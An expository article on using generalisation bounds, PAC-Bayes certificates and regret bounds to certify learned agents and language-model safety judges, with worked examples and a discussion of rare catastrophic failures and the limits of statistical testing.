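# Generalisation bounds and regret bounds as safety certificates for learned agents

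## Policies, losses and regret: what a bound says

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how badly a learned system will do on new cases, given how it did on cases already observed. A regret bound is an upper limit on how much worse a learning agent does than a stated standard, such as the best fixed strategy it could have followed. Both come from statistical learning theory, which studies what can be inferred from limited data, and both have drawn interest from people who must decide whether an AI system is safe to release. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems using a bound on their probability of failure. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks for learning-theoretic guarantees that cover agents running on the largest current hardware. In this sense, a certificate is a proved bound, together with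 the assumptions its proof needs, offered as evidence that a system is safe enough.

### Agents, environments and policies

An agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number that scores the step) and moves from its current state to a new one. One complete run is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. For a warehouse robot, the state might be the positions of all the shelves, boxes and people, and the actions might be motor commands. The robot might get a reward of one point for each delivered box, and the horizon might be the number of steps in one shift. The robot usually sees only the part of the state that its cameras show.

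A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. It may be a short table or a neural network with billions of parameters.

In many environments the agent's actions influence which state comes next. Such an environment is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the source for much of what follows, gives a medical example. Successive treatments of one patient form such a process, because each treatment alters the condition that the next must address, while treatments of different patients do not. When the same patient is treated repeatedly, an early mistake can worsen all later outcomes, and some mistakes lead into a trap, a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached.

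### Loss and risk

A loss is a number that measures how bad the outcome of a case was. Most of the theory assumes that it lies between 0 and 1. For the warehouse robot, the simplest choice is a loss of 1 for any episode with a collision and 0 for any other. Whoever uses the system chooses the loss. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner, the value of the house, and a false alarm costs 2,000 for the fire brigade. The same alarm in a more expensive house needs a different table of losses. The loss in a certificate also need not match the reward used in training. For example, a robot can learn from a reward for deliveries while its testers count collisions.

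The risk of a policy is its expected loss on cases from a stated distribution. With the collision loss, risk is simply the probability that an episode contains a collision. Nobody can observe it directly. What testers can observe is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n cases they ran. Writing π for the policy, Z for a case and ℓ for the loss:

R(π) = E[ ℓ(π, Z) ]  (risk)

R̂(π) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(π, Z₁) + … + ℓ(π, Zₙ) ]  (empirical risk)

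To infer the first quantity from the second, the theory assumes that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that every case comes from the same distribution. Independent means that the outcome of one case gives no information about the outcome of another, as with coin flips. The steps within an episode are not independent, since the robot's position now depends on its position a second ago. Whole episodes can be independent if the testers set up each one afresh and the agent keeps no memory between them. Each case here is therefore an episode rather than an action.

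The certification distribution supplies the test cases, and the deployment distribution supplies the cases the system handles in use. Any difference between them is a distribution shift.

### The simplest bound

Suppose that the developers fix a policy and only afterwards draw n test episodes. The n losses are then i.i.d. numbers between 0 and 1, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 applies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

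R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The tester picks a small δ in advance. It is the probability that the estimate from the sample is off by more than the margin, and 1 − δ is the confidence level.

The proof is short. Call the gap between risk and empirical risk Δ. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its mean divided by that level. Applied to e^(λΔ), for some positive number λ, it gives

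P(Δ ≥ ε) ≤ E[ e^(λΔ) ] / e^(λε).

Because the episodes are independent, the mean on the right splits into a product of n factors, one per episode. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most e^(λ²/(8n²)) and the product is at most e^(λ²/(8n)). Choosing λ = 4nε minimises the whole expression, giving e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) derives the same margin as one of a family of bounds. The others use different assumptions about how the losses vary and depend on one another.

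Seldin points out that the product step fails without independence, and that one can construct dependent variables whose average never converges to the true mean. In an extreme case, a simulator replays one starting position 10,000 times to a robot that always reacts in the same way, and the 10,000 results give the testers no more information than a single result would.

The derivation does not depend on the policy's inner structure. A very large neural network gets the same margin as a lookup table, as long as the developers fixed the policy before drawing the test sample.

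Suppose 200 of 10,000 test episodes, or 2%, contain a failure, and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 1/δ is about 3.0. Dividing this by 20,000 gives 0.00015, whose square root is about 0.012. The margin is therefore about 1.2 percentage points, and the certified failure rate is at most about 3.2%.

Narrowing the margin takes far more data than raising the confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes, and a margin of a tenth of a point would take about 1.5 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% with the original 10,000 episodes widens the margin only from 1.2 points to 1.9.

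The figure of 3.2% is a rather high upper bound, not an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for losses that vary as much as fair coin flips, and failures at a rate of 2% vary much less than that. The kl inequality, a sharper one in Seldin's book, takes account of how close the observed rate is to zero and gives about 2.4% for the same 200 failures. *Bounding the Black Box* bases its proposal on Hoeffding's inequality and concedes that developers may retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough.

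### What "with probability 95%" refers to

The 95% refers to the random draw of the test sample. The policy's true failure rate is fixed but unknown, while the empirical risk varies from one test to another. If the testers repeated the test many times, drawing 10,000 new episodes and recomputing the limit each time, at most 5% of the limits would fall below the true rate. Seldin explains this carefully because the inequality is usually written with the risk alone on the left, which makes the risk look like the random quantity.

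The certificate puts an upper bound of 3.2% on the share of episodes that fail, and the 95% means that at most 5% of tests designed this way would give a bound below the true failure rate. The 95% is not the probability that the robot's next action is safe, or that this particular robot's failure rate is below 3.2%. The second probability would require a prior opinion about failure rates, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use. A tester who happens to draw a misleading sample, such as a thousand heads in a row from a fair coin, cannot tell from the sample that it is misleading.

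If an authority tested 200 systems in this way, an average of up to ten limits could be too low. *Bounding the Black Box* says that regulators and legal frameworks must explicitly allow for this possibility.

### Choosing a policy with the test episodes

The theorem requires the policy to be fixed before the sample is drawn. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, derives the bound for held-out data by first fixing the classifier and then treating its errors on the held-out cases as i.i.d. If the developers used the episodes to choose the policy, the same calculation no longer gives a valid bound.

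A policy could, for example, store a correct response to each of the 10,000 episodes and act at random everywhere else. Its empirical risk would be zero, so the formula would certify a failure rate of at most 1.2%, but its failure rate on new episodes could be anything. Because the policy depends on the stored episodes, its performance on them is not evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

Milder forms of selection cause the same kind of problem. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. A developer who tests twenty policies at δ = 0.05 accepts a 5% chance of a misleading sample for each. Those chances can add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee for the policy that scored best.

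Even a test set gives a biased score for a model if the developer used that set to choose it. In another of Seldin's examples, a developer tests one model, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, and keeps the network because it does better on the same test set. The developer can get an unbiased score by testing the network on fresh episodes or on episodes set aside from the start. The alternative is to widen the margin by a complexity penalty, a term that grows with the range of policies the developer used the data to choose from.

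### Two kinds of regret

An agent that keeps learning while it acts has no fixed policy to test in this way. The usual measure for these agents is regret, a term with two easily confused meanings.

The regret of a fixed policy is how much less reward it is expected to earn than the best available policy. For a policy π, this is V(π*) − V(π), where V(π) is the expected total reward of π over an episode and π* is the best available policy. If a robot delivers 97 boxes a shift on average and the best policy would deliver 100, the robot's policy has a regret of 3 boxes per shift.

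Cumulative regret is the total that a learning agent gives up over time, mistakes made while learning included, compared with a stated comparator. The comparator is the policy or set of policies against which one measures. In Seldin's basic setting there is a table of losses with one row for each action and one column for each round. The agent picks a row in every round and suffers the loss it finds there. After T rounds, with A(t) for the action taken in round t, the cumulative regret is

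Reg(T) = Σ ℓ(t, A(t)) − minₐ Σ ℓ(t, a),

where both sums run over the T rounds. The comparator here is the best single action in hindsight. (Losses take the place of rewards, which changes the sign and nothing else.)

Theorists usually look for a cumulative regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. One agent may reach a total of 100 after 10,000 rounds by doing as badly as possible for the first hundred and matching the comparator from then on, in which case its final policy has no regret. Another may reach the same total by following a fixed policy whose regret averages 0.01 per round. A bound on the total does not distinguish the two, and it does not rule out a serious error in any given round.

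Regret measures a policy's loss relative to that of the best available policy, while risk measures the policy's expected loss itself. If the best available policy collides in 30% of episodes, a policy with the same collision rate can have zero regret.

A further limitation is that Seldin's setting fixes the table of losses before the first round, so the agent's actions cannot make later rounds worse. In a Markov decision process they can, so a regret bound there needs extra assumptions about whether the agent can recover from them.

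### From a bound to a safety argument

A bound is a theorem about risk or regret. Using it to certify that a system is safe enough to deploy requires four further premises.

1. The loss measures the harm. This can fail because testers score what they are able to count, and a harm outside the score leaves the bound exactly as it was.
2. The sample comes from the deployment distribution. This can fail because users, adversaries or the system's own effects on its surroundings change the cases that it meets.
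3. A low average is safe enough. This can fail where a single error is catastrophic, since a low average is compatible with one.
4. The mathematical assumptions hold of the system that is deployed. This can fail because the episodes were not independent, because somebody altered the policy after the test, or because the true environment was not among those that the proof covers.

For a regret bound the first premise concerns the reward, and the third has to include the claim that the comparator is itself safe.

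*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, gives a similar list. It holds that any inference from test to deployment needs a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the cases tested. The third requirement would follow from the other two if testers always drew fresh cases from the deployment distribution after fixing the policy. It is listed separately because real benchmarks are often fixed lists, which a model can learn to pass. The list omits the choice of loss, but the paper says elsewhere that a measured harm rate depends on the scoring rule, the threat model and the method of eliciting and sampling responses as well as on the model, so changing the scoring rule changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

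Testing can support some of the four premises more than others. Careful procedure can do much to justify the fourth, at least for a fixed policy, and whether the second holds depends on how the testers obtain their cases. The first and third are judgements about what counts as harm and how much of it is tolerable, which no number of episodes can settle. In the worked example, running 100,000 episodes instead of 10,000 would cut the margin from 1.2 points to 0.4, but it would not make any of the premises more likely to be true.

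Some recent papers on certificates acknowledge that their guarantees depend on assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) bounds the probability that an AI agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a set number of attempts. It identifies its main risk as people reading such bounds as unconditional safety claims. Its certificates depend on assumptions about the model of the task and about how results transfer from one setting to another, which the audits behind them do not test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Its basic method assumes i.i.d. inputs from the deployment distribution, and a separate extension handles test tasks from a different distribution.

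## How generalisation bounds are computed for large models

Developers who use the same data to choose a model and to certify it have to add a complexity penalty to the margin. For large neural networks, the penalties that have worked best so far depend on description length, the number of bits needed to reconstruct the trained model under a code fixed in advance.

### Deriving the description-length bound

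The developer in the earlier example tests twenty policies on the same 10,000 episodes and keeps the one with the best score. If the developer allows each policy only a twentieth of the 5% chance of a misleading sample, the chances add up to at most 5%, and the limit holds for whichever policy wins. This step uses the union bound: the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here it raises the logarithm in Hoeffding's margin from about 3.0 to about 6.0, which widens the margin only from 1.2 percentage points to 1.7.

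Training a neural network means choosing among far more than twenty candidates, so equal shares of the 5% would be too small to be useful. The description-length bound gives larger shares to models with shorter descriptions.

1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives every possible model h its own string of |h| bits. No string may be the beginning of another, so that a decoder can tell where each one ends. For any such code, the numbers 2^(−|h|) add up to at most 1 over all the models, a fact known as Kraft's inequality.
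2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, with its own failure probability δ(h). The margin for that model is √( ln(1/δ(h)) / 2n ).
3. Set δ(h) = δ · 2^(−|h|), so that each extra bit halves a model's share. Then ln(1/δ(h)) = |h| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ).
4. Apply the union bound. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies its own inequality at once:

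R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (|h| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Because the inequality holds for all models simultaneously, the developers can pick any of them after looking at the data. They can use any training method and compute the empirical risk on the same examples they used for training.

A model that has memorised n random yes-or-no labels is a good check on the formula. Its empirical risk is zero, but it does no better than chance on new cases, so its risk is 0.5. Describing it takes about n bits, because the description must contain the labels. The margin is then about √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59, so the bound is correctly above the true risk of 0.5.

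The margin depends on the ratio of bits to examples. A network with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 128 billion bits, so its developers would need more than four trillion labelled examples to get the margin down to 0.1. Researchers working on language models therefore usually start from a network that someone else has already trained and count only the bits needed to describe their changes to it.

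### PAC-Bayes bounds and the prior

The description-length bound is a special case of a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). In the general form, the learner produces a probability distribution Q over models, called the posterior, and draws a model from it at random for each case. The bound compares Q with another distribution P, the prior, chosen before the data were seen. One classic version, due to David McAllester, is

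E[R(h)] ≤ E[R̂(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / 2n ),

where both expectations are over models drawn from Q. The penalty KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q moves its weight to models that P considered unlikely.

If Q puts all its weight on a single model h, and P gives each model h probability 2^(−|h|), the divergence is exactly |h| · ln 2. The formula then reduces to the description-length bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

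The bound is valid as long as the prior does not depend on the sample used to compute the bound. The prior does not have to reflect anyone's beliefs about which models are good, though a badly chosen one makes the bound loose. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) stress in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* that "prior" and "posterior" do not have their usual Bayesian meaning here, since no likelihood has to link them.

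Developers can split their data in two. They use the first part to find a promising region of models, centre the prior there, and compute the bound on the second part alone. The divergence shrinks because the final model lies close to the prior, but n shrinks as well.

### Why earlier bounds were vacuous

Older bounds depend on the complexity of a whole class of models. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best member of the class can match random noise on the sample. For modern networks, both measures usually give vacuous bounds, such as an error rate of at most 100%.

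In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of standard image datasets with random ones and found that ordinary deep networks could still fit the training set perfectly. The same architectures generalised well when trained on the true labels. A bound that allows the same gap between training and test error for every network in the class must therefore allow a gap large enough for the networks that memorised random labels.

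In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for networks with many more parameters than training examples. It covered networks with random noise in their weights, so a whole region of similar networks had to perform well. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter argued that proofs based on uniform convergence might never explain why deep networks generalise. Uniform convergence means that empirical risk is close to true risk for all the models in a set simultaneously. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which gradient descent, the standard training method, finds classifiers with very low test error, yet a uniform convergence bound is almost vacuous even when the set contains only those classifiers. Their examples do not rule out useful bounds for a compressed or randomised version of a network.

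In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended the compression approach to language model pre-training, with bounds on how well a compressed model predicts text. Two papers from 2026 applied the same approach to models fine-tuned for more specific tasks.

### Certificates for safety judges

A safety judge is a language model that reads a prompt, a response or both and decides whether they are safe. Developers use such judges to monitor other models because people cannot read every output. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) computed certificates for judges built from five existing guardrail models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion.

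The researchers fine-tuned each guardrail on four public benchmarks. Egida contains attempts to get round the safety training of ten open-weight models, along with the models' responses. Five annotators labelled each response. OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts. Aegis 2.0 has labels for both prompts and responses, and BeaverTails has labels for responses from a single 7-billion-parameter model. The main loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The researchers also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between the guardrail's predicted probability and the true label, which penalises a guardrail for being confidently wrong.

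Fine-tuning trained an adaptor, a small addition to the guardrail's weights, and left the weights themselves unchanged. The standard kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Even after rounding and compression, the LoRA adaptors for BeaverTails took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. LoRA-XS trains only a two-by-two or four-by-four matrix for each weight matrix. TinyLoRA goes further and trains only a handful of numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into a weight change. In its smallest form, all the weight matrices in a layer share the same few numbers.

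At that size, overhead takes up most of the bits. To store a number in 2 bits, the software rounds it to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, and it has to store the scale too. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers. With one trained number per layer, the numbers take 64 bits, but a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512, for a total of 576. The paper's new variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the entire network and needs only 80 bits.

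With δ = 0.05 and Egida's 792 examples, shortening the description from 576 bits to 80 reduces the margin in the description-length formula from about 0.50 to about 0.19. An 800,000-bit LoRA adaptor has a margin of about 0.96 on BeaverTails, even with that benchmark's 300,567 examples, so an error rate above 4% on the training data would put the bound above 100%.

These bit counts omit three small parts of the full description: a random seed, a flag for the compression method and a code for the description's length. For an 80-bit description, the length code adds 11 bits, which raises the margin from 0.19 to 0.20. But the paper's own bound, which is equivalent to a PAC-Bayes version of the kl inequality, is tighter than the formula derived above by roughly 0.015 on average.

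The table gives the range across the five guardrails for the loss that counts wrong classifications. Test error is the share of mistakes on separate test data after rounding, and a certificate is a proved upper limit on the error rate. The LoRA certificate was 1.000 in every case.

| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-XS certificate | LoRA-GT certificate |
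|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.961–0.996 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.885–0.965 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.315–0.397 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.213–0.243 | 0.169–0.226 |

LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of guardrail, benchmark and loss. On BeaverTails, its certificates are within about two percentage points of the measured test error. The price is a less accurate judge, with a test error 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's. The cost can be much larger elsewhere. On Aegis, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard made mistakes on 28.2% of test cases with LoRA-GT, against 11.8% with LoRA. (The comparison slightly favours LoRA, since the paper reports the LoRA setting with the lowest test error and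 the LoRA-GT setting with the tightest certificate.)

The certificates for the two small benchmarks are non-vacuous but weak. A limit of 0.36 on Egida allows a judge to be wrong in more than a third of cases, which few developers would accept for a safety decision. The LoRA-XS certificates there are between 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip, and 1.

The best level of compression depends on the amount of data. With LoRA-GT, rounding to 2 bits gave the best average certificates on the two small benchmarks, where each extra bit loosens the bound more. On the two large ones, 4 bits worked better because the extra bits barely loosened the bound and coarser rounding caused more mistakes.

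The length of the adaptor mattered more than the size of the guardrail. The frozen guardrail adds no bits to the description because it is part of the decoder that turns the description back into a working judge. This holds only if nobody trained the guardrail on the certification examples. If some of them were in its training data, the prior would depend on the sample and the theorem would not apply. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of the benchmarks being in the guardrails' training data, but an outsider usually cannot check this.

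### Certificates for models trained on verifiable rewards

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived a bound that covers both this randomness and the random choice of problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and assigns the reward, for example by running tests on generated code.

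The obstacle is that the distribution of answers depends on the model, which depends on the data. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with the standard Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next word, they draw a random number from a fixed distribution and add it to the model's score for that word, then choose the word with the highest total. This produces each word with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. The random numbers now come from the same distribution for every model, and the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply as before.

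Let V(h) be the expected reward of model h, with rewards between 0 and 1. With n prompts and k answers to each, the result is a lower limit:

V(h) ≥ average reward − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (|h| · ln 2 + 2 ln |h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The 1 in the first bracket comes from the choice of prompts, and the 1/√k comes from sampling answers. The experiments used k = 64 answers per prompt, so sampling answers widened the margin by only an eighth. Generating more answers requires only computing time, but reducing the part of the margin that comes from the choice of prompts requires new problems.

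Zhu and colleagues applied the bound to the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B in four domains: mathematics (456,285 problems), programming (504,885), general knowledge (438,908) and the translation of questions into database queries (2,544,390). LoRA adaptors again took too many bits, and training a tiny adaptor directly by reinforcement learning gave poor results. The researchers therefore trained a "teacher" with a large LoRA adaptor, then trained a "student" with a TinyLoRA adaptor to imitate it word by word. They rounded the student's 3,984 trained numbers to five levels, which gave final descriptions of 3,426 to 7,987 bits. The bound depends only on the student, not on how the researchers found it, so the teacher's size does not affect it.

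The limits were 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The formula accounts for most of the gap between the limits and the student's accuracy. For mathematics, 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems give a margin of about 8.6 points, and estimating the average reward from a random 4,096 of the problems adds another 2.2 points. For database queries, where there are far more problems, the two margins total about 6 points.

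Some of the largest gain may come simply from learning the strict answer format that the database task requires. In a separate calculation with the training reward, the base model scored just 0.04. The bound does not distinguish learning the format from learning to write better queries, but it does show that the improvement extends to new questions from the same source.

The method also extends to agents that take several steps. In the database task, the model could send exploratory queries for up to five turns before answering. If the environment responds deterministically, the exchange is still a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the proof does not change. If the environment is random, its randomness must also come from a source that does not depend on the model. The theory does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time. Both this bound and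 the one for judges assume that the distribution of cases stays the same.

### Certificates for control policies

Tasdighi and colleagues worked on policies for physical control, such as making a legged robot walk. They used an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each action.

After training, the researchers stopped updating the policy, ran it for evaluation episodes and recorded the returns, which are the total rewards from each point onward, with later rewards counting for less. The PAC-Bayes theorem requires i.i.d. data, but returns from the same episode are not independent, so the researchers kept only some of the returns. They then trained probabilistic neural networks on the remaining returns and computed PAC-Bayes bounds on the networks' losses.

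To tighten the bounds, they divided the data into several parts and worked through them in order. The network from one part serves as the prior for the next. At stage t, the bound on the loss has the form

B(t) = E(t) + κ(t) · B(t−1),

where κ(t) is a factor below 1 and E(t) bounds how far the new network's loss exceeds κ(t) times the old one's. For example, if the previous bound was 0.30, κ is 0.5 and the excess is at most 0.05, the new bound is 0.20. The method pays off because two similar networks tend to do well and badly on the same cases. The difference between their losses therefore varies less than either loss does, and a less variable quantity is easier to bound.

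Tasdighi and colleagues report that a small number of evaluation episodes was enough for accurate certificates on several locomotion tasks. The certificates were tighter with more stages and for more expert policies, and the researchers consider them tight enough for practical use.

A simpler certificate is available for the policy itself. The policy is fixed before the evaluation episodes begin, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to its average return per episode, with no prior or complexity penalty. The researchers need the recursive method for the networks they fitted to the returns, because those networks depend on the evaluation data.

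### The certified model is the compressed one

In the work on judges and on verifiable rewards, the bound applies to the model that the decoder rebuilds from the short description. A company has no certificate for the system it is running if it certifies an adaptor rounded to 2 bits but deploys the full-precision version, or certifies a student but deploys the teacher. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. In three of the four domains, imitation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, in addition to the margin in the bound.

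One can extend a compressed model's certificate to the original model by bounding how often the two disagree. If the loss counts wrong classifications, the original's error rate is at most the compressed model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. A heavily compressed model may disagree with the original often, and the resulting bound may then be of little use.

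Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, object that compressing a language model's weights substantially harms its performance. They compress its internal activity instead. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on that activity, rewrites it as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Their complexity penalty depends on the number of features that are active anywhere in the data (around 10,000) instead of the number of parameters (around a billion). A separate term covers the difference in loss between the original model and a version that runs on the rewritten activity. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound becomes better than random guessing at about 50,000 samples.

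### Comparison with a held-out test

A test on held-out data needs no complexity penalty. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if the model is chosen independently of the evaluation problems, the description-length terms disappear and only an ordinary Hoeffding margin remains.

LoRA safety judges are more accurate than LoRA-GT ones, but their PAC-Bayes certificates are all vacuous. A held-out test gives LoRA a better certificate than PAC-Bayes gives LoRA-GT. On the 196 test examples in Egida, the best of six LoRA settings had an error rate of 8.7% to 11.2%, depending on the guardrail. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ divided by six to allow for the choice of setting, then bounds the true error rate at 0.20 to 0.22, while the PAC-Bayes certificates for LoRA-GT start at 0.36. On BeaverTails, which has 33,396 test examples, the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.15 for LoRA,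 compared with PAC-Bayes certificates of 0.169 to 0.226 for LoRA-GT.

Defenders of complexity-based bounds have two main replies. The first is that a held-out test uses up data. Labelled safety examples are expensive, and a developer with only 792 may want to train on all of them. Lamb and colleagues tested this by holding back between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and comparing the held-out bounds with their PAC-Bayes certificates. When the held-out share was small, the certificates were tighter on all four benchmarks, by up to 0.27 on Egida. The held-out bounds became tighter at about 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and at about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other.

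Ten per cent of Egida is only 79 examples. The advantage therefore seems real, but only for developers who have under a few thousand labelled cases and cannot spare a tenth of them. A held-out test also allows a larger and more accurate adaptor, which reduces the advantage further.

The second reply is that a held-out test measures how well a model does but doesn't explain why. Two judges that make the same number of mistakes on the test set get the same bound, even if one has a description a thousand times as long as the other's. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal rely entirely on this argument. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound on the frozen language model would be numerically tighter than their own, and defend the looser bound as a link between generalisation and the model's internal structure. The gap is large, since Hoeffding's margin at 50,000 samples and 95% confidence is only about half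 a per cent of the range of the loss.

The second reply matters little to somebody deciding whether to release a system. A certificate is meant to limit the failure rate, so one that offers an explanation but a higher limit is less useful for that decision. The explanation could still be valuable to researchers, provided that the complexity measure in the bound tracks how well models generalise.

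### Whether complexity measures predict generalisation

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang and colleagues tested whether networks with higher complexity scores also have a larger generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. They trained more than 10,000 image-recognition networks, varying settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and computed over 40 complexity measures for each. Measures based on sharpness, meaning how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, predicted the gap best. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some tended to be higher for networks with a smaller gap.

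In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar and colleagues studied bounds computed only from the training data and the trained model, for models large enough to fit almost any data. They proved that no such bound can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution of cases. A bound can still be tight in particular situations, but showing that it is tight in a given situation requires further assumptions about the algorithm or the data.

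In newer experiments with safety judges, Lamb and colleagues found that shorter adaptors almost always had tighter certificates. This is roughly what the formula alone predicts, because description length is one of its inputs. Test error showed the opposite pattern. LoRA had by far the longest descriptions, but it had the lowest test error in all 40 combinations. Its descriptions are too long for the bound to explain its low error on new cases.

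A smaller experiment in the same paper compared two ways of choosing among nine LoRA-GT settings for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard. Choosing the setting with the tightest certificate gave an average test error of 21.7% over the four benchmarks, while choosing the one with the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data gave 20.9%. The largest difference was on Egida, where the errors were 20.4% and 16.8%, but that is only seven more mistakes on a test set of 196 cases.

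## Average error and rare catastrophic failure

Even if the test cases come from the deployment distribution and every assumption behind a bound holds, the certificate limits only the average loss. A disaster that happens once in a million cases barely changes that average, so a correct certificate may not rule out disasters.

### The rule of three

The best possible test result is no failures at all. If a system fails with probability p in each case and the cases are independent, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest p left over satisfies

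(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because (1 − p)ⁿ is at most e^(−pn), this p is at most ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

If the warehouse robot completes 10,000 episodes without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 1.2% for the same result, about forty times as high. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million with the rule of three takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure takes about 4.7 million trials.

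If the developers used the same cases to choose the model and to test it, the penalty for a description of |h| bits raises the 3 to |h| · ln 2 + 3. Even for an 80-bit adaptor, the smallest in the work on safety judges, the number of clean examples required rises from 3 million to about 58 million.

A system that is used 100 million times a day and fails once in a million uses still fails about 100 times a day. To have a 95% chance of a day without failures, it would need a failure rate of about one in two billion. Certifying that rate would take around 6 billion trials without a failure.

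### Testing life-critical software

Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. A common requirement for flight-critical components of commercial aircraft is a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 3,400 years.

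Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the very low failure rates such software needs. They also rejected two possible shortcuts. The first is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the failures seen while programmers find and fix bugs. They found that these models still require too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs together, so that the system can still work when one of them fails. This works well if the programs fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs would then both fail on the same run only once in 10 billion. But checking directly that joint failures are that rare takes as many runs as testing the combined system.

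Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability for software. Suppose a Bayesian tester initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, then sees n trials without a failure. The probability that the next n trials will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than a half when n is large. A million clean trials would therefore give only about even odds of another million. A tester who starts with a more favourable prior can be more confident, but the evidence for that prior has to come from outside the test.

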